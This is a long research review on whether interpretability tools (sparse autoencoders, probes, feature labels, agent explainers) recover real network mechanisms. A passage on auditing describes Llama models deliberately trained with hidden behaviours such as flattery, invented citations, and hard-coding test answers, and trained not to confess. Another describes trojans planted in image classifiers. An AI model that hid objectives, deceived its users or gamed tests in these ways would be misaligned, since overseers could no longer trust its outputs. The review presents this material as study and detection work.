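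Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a more extreme case. The experiment used standard SAEs, which penalise total activation, and planted 256 features in 64 dimensions. Some of the features came in nested pairs, in which one feature could be present only if the other was. The plan for the experiment came from a research agenda that expected an SAE either to recover all the features or to merge nested pairs. Plascencia saw neither outcome in 200 runs that followed the plan exactly, nor in 3,300 runs that used a faster training method to cover every combination of settings. (In a third of the faster runs, the dictionary was too small for full recovery.)

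The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but used the wrong directions. The dictionary entry closest to a planted feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and the test required 0.95. In the 200 main runs, the SAEs averaged about 75 to 120 active entries per example, counting even very weak ones, although 4 to 8 would have been enough with the planted features. The active entries outnumbered the data's dimensions, which makes reconstruction easy. Doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing.

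A researcher who preferred low L0 would have chosen the planted dictionary over all of these. The results therefore count against this way of training SAEs more than against sparsity as a criterion. Plascencia tested only the plain design, and researchers developed others, such as TopK, partly to avoid the side effects of the plain design's penalty.

### When the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one

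Sparsity can also favour the wrong dictionary even when training works perfectly. In absorption, entries for "bird" and "any other animal" replace the true features, "bird" and "animal", because a bird then activates one entry instead of two, which lowers L0. A researcher who used the second entry to detect animals would miss every bird. Plascencia cites a proof that, for two nested features, the best possible dictionary under the sparse-coding objective merges them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found absorption in SAEs trained on visual data, along with a softer form in which the general entry weakens as the specific one gets stronger, rather than switching off. For example, an entry for tennis might weaken as the evidence for a tennis racket increases.

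Setting L0 too low can have a similar effect. Suppose feature B occurs only with feature A, and only one dictionary entry may be active at a time. A dictionary with entries for "A alone" and "A and B together" reconstructs every input perfectly, while the true dictionary, with one entry for A and one for B, loses part of the input whenever both are present. *Sparse but Wrong: Incorrect L0 Leads to Incorrect Features in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, states the general point in its title.

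Another error, hedging, occurs when a dictionary has too few entries for the features in the data. Suppose A is present on 10% of inputs, B is present on half of those inputs and no others, and the dictionary has only one entry. If the entry points along A, the average squared error is 0.05, because B is lost. The best direction is roughly A + 0.62B, which cuts the error to 0.019. The entry then represents a mixture that the researcher never planted, and this mixture lowers the error because A and B are correlated.

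*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one benchmark. It has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings can't be active together. Some features are also correlated, and some are much more common than others. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, because real dictionaries are probably also too small to hold every feature.

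The main score, F1, combines how often the planted feature is present when its entry is active with how often the entry is active when the feature is present. The best SAEs used the Matryoshka design and reached about 0.88. Ordinary classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The information was easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs didn't fully separate it without labels. Raising L0 reduced missed cases but increased false alarms.

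Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best but recovered features poorly. This design picks dictionary entries one by one, subtracting each entry's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of features got worse. It had apparently learned to use accidental overlaps between directions.

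The ranking of designs is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark and ranked TopK first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK, and the two teams measured recovery differently.

### The shape each design expects

All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design makes further assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and can find only concepts that fit those assumptions.

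In a standard or JumpReLU SAE, an entry is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. This works for a concept that a flat boundary can separate from the others. But if three concepts form clusters at distances 1, 2 and 3 along the same line, any boundary that has the cluster at 2 on its active side also has the cluster at 1 or the one at 3 on that side, so no entry can be active for the middle concept alone.

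In a TopK SAE, an entry is active only if it is among the k strongest. This allows more flexible boundaries, provided the concepts lie at different angles. But TopK uses the same number of entries on every input, as if every concept were equally complex.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters. For a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, the best entries in standard and JumpReLU SAEs had F1 scores of at most 0.5, compared with 1 for a well-separated cluster. Another test used five clusters that each varied along between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's number of dimensions.

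They also built a new design, SpaDE, whose entries respond to how close an input is to learned reference points. It isolated both kinds of cluster perfectly, but it is built on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and it sometimes split one concept into several. The study also focused on mutually exclusive concepts, whereas superposition concerns features that occur together and add up.

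Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model arranges the days of the week, temperatures and colours along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved the activations from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output changed smoothly, so the shape seems to affect the output.

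A circle shows why this is a problem for a sparsity preference. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with 12 directions, 30 degrees apart, and activates only the nearest one. It then reproduces about 98% of the squared length of the points on the circle. Rotating all 12 directions by 10 degrees changes every dictionary entry but leaves the reconstruction error, L0 and dictionary size unchanged. There are infinitely many such dictionaries, and no entry in any of them is a natural unit.

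Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and trained TopK SAEs with different values of k. Around k = 4, a small fixed group of entries represented each shape. With a lower k, different entries covered different fragments of a shape, and with a higher k, many redundant entries overlapped. In the Llama model, none of the five SAE designs they tried found a compact group. Among the entries for calendar years, some were active for one year in every ten, apparently tracking the last digit, and others tracked the decade. Researchers can sometimes reassemble a shape by looking for entries whose activity depends on one another, but Bhalla and colleagues consider this an unreliable workaround.

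Language adds a further complication, because its features persist and change over time. The sparsity penalty amounts to a prior on the strength f of each entry i at each token t:

$$P(f) \propto \prod_t \prod_i e^{-c\, f_{i,t}}$$

where c grows with the penalty's weight λ. Because the prior is a product, it treats every strength as independent of all the others, including the strength of the same entry one word earlier. Real text doesn't work like this, since a passage about a wedding will probably still be about a wedding at the next word. Lubana, Rager and Hindupur (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that language models' activations conflict with this assumption, because the number of dimensions in use grows over a text and correlations between concepts depend on the context. Their alternative method splits each activation into a part that earlier text predicts and a part that is new.

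### Random dictionaries on real activations

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual measures can at least distinguish a trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and a Llama model, and compared them with three random baselines. The first kept the dictionary's directions fixed at random values. The second let them move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each entry is active, at random values.

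The table shows results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a concept, such as sentiment, from a single entry. The editing score measures, for example, whether changing some entries can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
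|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, which measures how well a written description of an entry predicts its activity, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. The best baselines for probing and editing scored 0.69 and 0.73, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both. Korznikov and colleagues cite these scores to conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. But the scores take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did equally well on all of them. Across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

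The baseline that did best overall is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so each entry can still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of up to 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Even if the directions are completely fixed, the encoder can learn when each entry should be active, which is what probing tests.

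The baselines still show that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's features, since partly random dictionaries score almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They also found that random versions of TopK scored close to the trained version on Gemma, and inferred that TopK's success with planted features was an artefact of the artificial data. That doesn't follow, because measures that barely distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones can't show whether TopK lost its advantage on Gemma.

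In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the benchmarks by training 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, which has planted features, and comparing their benchmark scores with how well they recovered those features. Probing scores tracked recovery reasonably well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9, but they were less useful for separating good SAEs from better ones. When the classifier could use 16 entries, almost every SAE scored above 99% on single features, although the SAEs' average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

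Two other measures failed. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the entries for one class leaves other classes unaffected. At its usual setting, it did not correlate with similarity to the planted directions. Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting entries can remove a bias from a classifier. It scored a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma, both measures could get worse as training continued.

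Chanin couldn't check interpretability or editing in this way, because the planted features have no verbal meaning and there is no language model to edit. Chanin also found that the single-entry probing scores of two individual runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging three runs, but their gap of 0.03 between the trained SAE and the best baseline is still small compared with the noise that remains.

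### Do repeated runs find the same features?

Researchers can check whether results repeat even when they don't know the right answer. Chanin reports that Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that only about 30% of features were shared when they trained the same SAE from different random starting points. Patrick Leask and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in the title of another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Results also depend on dictionary size. In one of Plascencia's comparisons, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 entries raised the share of planted features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%, but in 5 of 20 runs it also split at least one feature between several entries.

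Features can reflect real structure even when agreement between runs is low. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that recurring features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. But they lie in regions of activation space that do recur, so different runs seem to divide the same region along different directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved concepts could cause this, and the circle with 12 entries would behave this way. In such cases, the group of entries is a better candidate for a real feature than any single entry.

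Some of the disagreement may come from too little training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched entries one to one and counted a pair as shared only if the two entries' encoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and their dictionary directions did too.

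| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared entries | Standard SAE, shared entries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most features still didn't match. In one weakly matched pair, the feature from the smaller run responded to the word "average" and the one from the larger run responded to mathematical formatting. In a strongly matched pair, both features responded to comparatives such as "more than". Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, two such runs will converge on the same features if there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. The planted tests give reasons to doubt both conditions.

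Independent runs could agree less than these figures. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched entries occupy the same position, out of thousands, in both dictionaries. This suggests that the runs began from the same random values.

Two dictionaries can also disagree without either being wrong. If a model has far more features than a dictionary has entries, each run could find a different set of real ones. Runs can also agree on a mistake. In Plascencia's experiment, all 20 runs at each setting ended in the same kind of failure, with almost identical losses. Absorption should also recur across runs, because training for sparsity favors it each time.

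### Checking the conditions on real activations

In these tests, TopK clearly succeeded only when the planted features were equally common. Those features were also linear directions and independent of each other, and Korznikov and colleagues had given the SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. Changing only the feature frequencies cut recovery from 99.9% to 43%.

Researchers can check some of these conditions in a real network, and the results so far are discouraging. Bhalla and colleagues found curved concepts by choosing concepts with a known order, such as days and temperatures. The activations that Lubana and colleagues studied weren't independent from one word to the next.

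Other conditions are much harder to check. Researchers would need a list of the features to measure how common each one is or which ones occur together, and they are using the SAE to find that list. The right L0 is unknown for the same reason. Korznikov and colleagues tried five values on Gemma, from 80 to 320. If the true number of active features is near one end of that range, an SAE at the other end has an L0 that is far off, and none of the benchmark scores would reliably reveal the error.

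Researchers can train a classifier on labelled examples of a concept they already know, then check whether any single dictionary entry detects it as well as the classifier does. This test can expose absorption, because the entry for animals will fail on birds while the classifier succeeds. However, it misses any feature that nobody thought to label.

Researchers could also plant features in real activations by adding a known direction to a random 1% of a language model's activations, training an SAE on the result and looking for that direction in its dictionary. They could vary how common the direction is, or add it only alongside a known concept, to measure when training misses or absorbs it. If the SAE recovered the direction, they would know that it can find linear, independent features of that frequency in this network, but not how many of the network's own features are like that.

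## Do readable explanations track the real mechanism?

Researchers usually check a feature's label by measuring how well it predicts when the feature is active. A clear label can pass this check without describing anything the network learned. Researchers can test how easily this happens by labeling the features of an untrained network.

### Clear labels for untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Unlike Korznikov and colleagues, who randomised parts of the SAE, they randomised the language model itself. One version was the model before its first training step. In two others, random numbers with the same mean and spread replaced the trained weights, either everywhere or everywhere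 except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input.

A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It then read snippets with some words highlighted and judged, from the label alone, whether those words activated the feature. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by AUROC. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The two versions differed more for the smallest models.

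A control network kept its trained weights but received fresh random numbers for every word, so two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common. It scored close to 0.5, the level of guessing. This suggests that the readable features came from each word having a consistent input. A network with random weights still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, which an SAE can find. In one untrained network, a feature was active on the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes, although its label included "people who train others". Another was active on "papers", including abrasive papers and a driver's papers.

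A label that names the word "papers" is accurate, since the feature responds to that word, but it isn't evidence that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may be accurately describing the little that a random network does.

The trained and random models differed in a way that the label scores missed. Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. It is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the random ones. Some trained features had both high entropy and a high label score, meaning that a single description covered many words and still predicted the feature well. In the random models, features that responded to more words tended to have worse labels. A clear label is therefore better evidence of learning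 when it covers many words than when it covers only one.

Heap and colleagues object to treating a high average label score as proof of interesting features, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested only the Pythia models, on one collection of text, and call their entropy measure preliminary. In a one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very small dictionaries also got about the same label scores as larger ones, even though they reconstructed the model's activations much worse.

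### Probes and a hundred random networks

Probes, the classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, support another readable kind of claim, such as "this layer represents sentiment". Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares it with the accuracy of probes on 100 random versions of the same network. If m of the B random versions do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

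$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

With B = 100, a result is significant at the usual 5% level if at most four random networks match it, since 5/101 is just under 0.05.

The first experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted whether a sentence was positive much better than guessing. But the trained network's probe was not significantly better than the probes on random networks at any layer, although it came closer in the later layers. Each probe's input was an average over all the words in a sentence. Words such as "wonderful" affect that average consistently even in a random network, so a probe can detect sentiment without the network being trained.

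In a second experiment, which tested for parts of speech such as noun and verb, BERT did beat its random versions, but only in the middle layers. The other layers contain this information too, according to the paper. Much of it is already present in the words themselves, so comparing BERT with guessing doesn't show what the network computed.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a smaller language model. This time the random versions of the model kept their trained embeddings, so the comparison measured what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers. The trained layers therefore add some information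 about location, but most of it is already in the embeddings.

BERT may still represent sentiment. A probe's success shows that a classifier can be trained to extract the information, but the claim that the network computes or uses sentiment needs separate evidence.

### A neuron with three meanings

Readable patterns can also mislead in a trained network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a clear label that didn't fit the other two.

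To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top-ranked sentences or ones drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 82% |
| Random draw | 14% |

Random directions produced readable patterns as often as neurons did. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

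Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 40 patterns in 25 sets, and another reported 23 in 40 sets.

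"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" did find some evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs checked showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. About 2% showed a steady trend in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

Later papers draw different conclusions from the result. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) takes it to mean that none of the patterns from individual datasets reflects what a neuron encodes. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that some neurons may not have this problem. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word and checks them on text from many sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its strongest activations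 in only one kind of text.

A neuron that responds to several patterns may still have a single role. The Llama neuron that responds to both a password cracker and a Gospel, which seem unrelated, promotes the word "John". Neuron 221's patterns might also have shared an effect that a study of its inputs alone would miss. Zhang and colleagues add that searching for a concept's neurons and searching for a neuron's concept can give different answers. For example, three neurons might all respond to tigers, while one of them also responds to cars.

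### Functions and flaws with known answers

In all these cases, researchers had no known correct explanations to compare theirs with. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions whose correct descriptions are known. Some do arithmetic or rearrange text, and others imitate neurons that respond to a topic, such as plants. One function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". An AI agent chooses inputs, sees the outputs and writes a description of the function.

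Schwettmann and colleagues found that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions usually captured a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. Suppose a function returns the capital of a country, with an exception for a few countries. The description "returns the capital of a country" is clearer than the true one and correct for most countries, but it is wrong because it omits the exception.

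An explanation can also pass a scoring rule despite such an omission. For functions of numbers, the agent writes code, which passes if its average squared error between −128 and 128 is less than a tenth of the function's average squared value. Suppose a function returns its input, except between 40 and 60, where it returns approximately 0. Code that ignores the exception has a relative error of about 0.04, so it passes, although the agent must also report any such interval separately. The omission matters if the inputs of interest lie between 40 and 60.

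FIND tests whether agents can describe what a function does from its inputs and outputs, which should be easier than describing how a network computes it. The result also dates from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in image classifiers and judged interpretability tools by whether they helped people discover them. A trojan is a hidden trigger that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Sixteen tools meant to highlight the parts of an image responsible for a decision often failed to reveal the trojan, even when the researchers supplied images containing the trigger. Someone looking for an unknown flaw wouldn't have those images.

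Casper and colleagues blame this kind of failure partly on the habit of studying a network through a fixed dataset. A trigger that appears in no image can't appear in any explanation based on those images. They therefore also tested seven methods that generate new inputs to show what a network responds to. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran into the same limitation, because each of their datasets suggested one clear answer and gave no sign of the answers suggested by the other datasets.

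### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Planting a behaviour in a language model lets researchers test whether readable features help an investigator reach the right conclusion. In a 2025 auditing game, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams found it. But a human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, and four teams are too few to compare many tools.

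In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flattered every user, while others invented citations about AI safety or favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

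Plain conversation succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tools didn't use the model's internals. One automatically wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. A similar tool that had the model write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and one that forced the model to begin its reply with chosen words reached 51.6%.

SAEs gave the investigator lists of active features with readable labels. These lists helped little overall, but they made a large difference for one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using plain conversation, and in 8 of 16 using features whose labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government. However, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs with each of two automated questioning tools.

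The benchmark may be somewhat unfair to SAEs because the dictionary came from the original Llama model. If training a hidden behaviour into the model created a new feature, the dictionary would have had no entry for it. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, which might make their models easier to audit than ones that develop bad behaviour on their own.

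Investigators could see a relevant label and still miss the correct explanation. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries from a separate auditing tool described this directly, but investigators called it sycophancy, a better-known fault.

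The clearest evidence could also be false. One tool shifted models' activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the models then often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. Investigators followed up these confessions, and the investigators' success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with plain conversation.

One of the preparatory experiments comes close to testing the preference for readable explanations. The SAE tool discarded positions in the text where the active features had no common theme, on the assumption that they were noise. Sheshadri and colleagues varied how strict this filter was and measured how often the remaining output contained strong evidence of the true behaviour. A moderate setting worked best, because a looser filter let in too much noise and a stricter one removed too many useful positions. Coherence was therefore of some help in finding evidence,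 but requiring too much of it discarded useful evidence. The comparison covered 12 models and relied on another language model to judge the evidence, and that judge may have recognised coherent evidence more easily.

### AI agents that explain circuits

The audits tested whether investigators could name a behaviour, which doesn't require knowing which parts of the network produce it. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of the parts themselves. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of the networks that Gupta and colleagues built with planted circuits. Khan and colleagues described each of the circuits' 163 components using the program behind the network.

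An agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but isn't told the task. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, designs an intervention to test the proposal and runs the code. If the result contradicts the proposal, it tries again, up to three times. It then assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its role and says what the whole network does. Two language models grade the descriptions as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower grade counts.

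| Model behind the agent | Right category | Average grade for descriptions | Right task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same category, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agents averaged little more than half the available marks.

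On a sample of 17 components, human raters found that explanations proposed by the stronger agents (GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini) almost always followed from what the agents had observed. Many of these explanations were still wrong or incomplete. Khan and colleagues trace most failures to the next stage, where agents planned experiments that didn't test the whole claim or wrote code that crashed.

In a network that flags spam, for example, the planted MLP recognises certain keywords. One agent claimed that the MLP combined information from earlier words to detect patterns at particular positions. An MLP works on each position separately, so it couldn't have gathered that information by itself. The agent planned to disable part of the MLP and see whether performance fell, but performance would have fallen under either explanation.

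Experiments improved the explanations. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks that Gemini identified correctly fell from 83% to 69%, and Claude's share fell from 75% to 65%. The other two agents lost three percentage points or less.

But an agent can sometimes identify the task without studying the mechanism. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers compared their system with Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, using the same Claude model for both. Each identified about 77% of the tasks. Claude Code intervened on the network in 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading it. Its descriptions of individual components were worse than the other system's, but someone reading only its account of the task wouldn't have noticed.

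Khan and colleagues tried to prevent agents from falling back on published circuits, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether they do. They left out the two networks for the Mary-and-John task because an agent might remember that circuit from the literature. They also cite a 2026 study by Haklay and colleagues, which found that tests based on published explanations are vulnerable to memorisation. An agent could do well on such a test by recalling the answer, without its explanation showing this.

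Khan and colleagues graded the agents' descriptions only for correctness, but the benchmark could support a more direct test of readability. People who didn't know the right answers could rate how clear each description was, and researchers could then check whether the clearer ones were more often correct.

Three of the agents also described a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in an ordinary Llama model. Researchers published the circuit after the agents' reported training cutoffs. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and three partly. Gemini, whose descriptions had scored highest on the planted circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that correlated with the answer for causes of it. One could read the answer from some components' activations, but intervening on them had little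 effect on the model's output.

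## Do known circuits predict new ones?

Researchers can use a circuit from one network as a guide to the next only if circuits recur, and there is some evidence that they do. Merullo and colleagues reported in 2023 that the Mary-and-John circuit from GPT-2 small reappears in the larger GPT-2 medium, where it shares about 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that did a particular job sometimes changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

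In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons that a Llama model uses for ordinary addition. Nearly all the neurons that do the adding in questions about months, weekdays and hours are among those 28. By contrast, *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) searched separately for each task's circuit and found that the circuits share few neurons. Circuits with little overlap may still implement the same mechanism, since Makou and colleagues found that a search can pick different connections for the same mechanism.

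How much recurs across networks also depends on what one counts. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two versions of the universality hypothesis. The strong version holds that similarly trained networks form the same features and circuits. The weak version holds only that they follow the same principles, which each network implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. The paper's results on small networks supported only the weak version, because the features a network learned varied with its random starting point.

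None of this shows whether researchers who expect a familiar circuit will find the right explanation. In three disputes, an earlier circuit influenced the next explanation, which later experiments tested.

### Adding on a circle

The first dispute began with Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and concluded that the networks add numbers by adding angles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so adding 10 and 3 means adding 300 degrees and 90 degrees. The total, 390 degrees, is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

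A network can do this with cosines and sines. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle of one step, and combines two numbers with the school formula

$$\cos(wa + wb) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and its counterpart for sines. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single circle separates neighbouring answers poorly. On a clock with 59 hours, one step is about 6 degrees, so an answer that is off by one scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the correct answer. On another circle, where each step covers 17 places, the same wrong answer is 104 degrees away and scores −0.24. Networks add up the scores from several such circles. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the circles as clocks running at different speeds, and *On the Mechanism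 and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the combined result as a majority vote.

The account also helped explain why such networks, like the one Sheppard and colleagues trained on division, solve new examples only long after fitting the training examples. Nanda and colleagues measured the circuit for adding angles growing steadily between those two points, which an explanation fitted only to the finished network would not have predicted.

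### Clocks and pizzas

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports networks that learned the same task in another way. The angle method, which they call the clock, has to multiply a value from one number by a value from the other, and attention can do that multiplication. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another whose attention always mixed the two numbers equally, and both learned to add.

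The network with fixed attention appeared to use the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. For 12 and 1, it lies at the same angle but close to the edge. For 6 and 7, it lies on the same line through the centre, but on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on this line. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the midpoint's line. Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza method because the regions around the lines look like slices.

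The pizza method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the method is still unreliable for pairs that are nearly opposite. The networks combine several circles to avoid this problem, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

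The two methods predict different scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\quad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much of the variation in the correct answer's score was unrelated to the distance between the numbers. They also compared the effect of a small change to the first number with the effect of a small change to the second. These effects should be similar for a pizza but not for a clock.

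| Measurement | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (low for a pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetry (high for a pizza) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy using one circle | 33% | not reported |
| Accuracy using three circles | 91% | 100% |

For single circles isolated in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock might have been satisfied with 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows this danger more clearly with artificial data, where functions built for either method explained 81% of the variance in data from the other. Researchers therefore have reason to keep looking for rival mechanisms even after they find a good fit.

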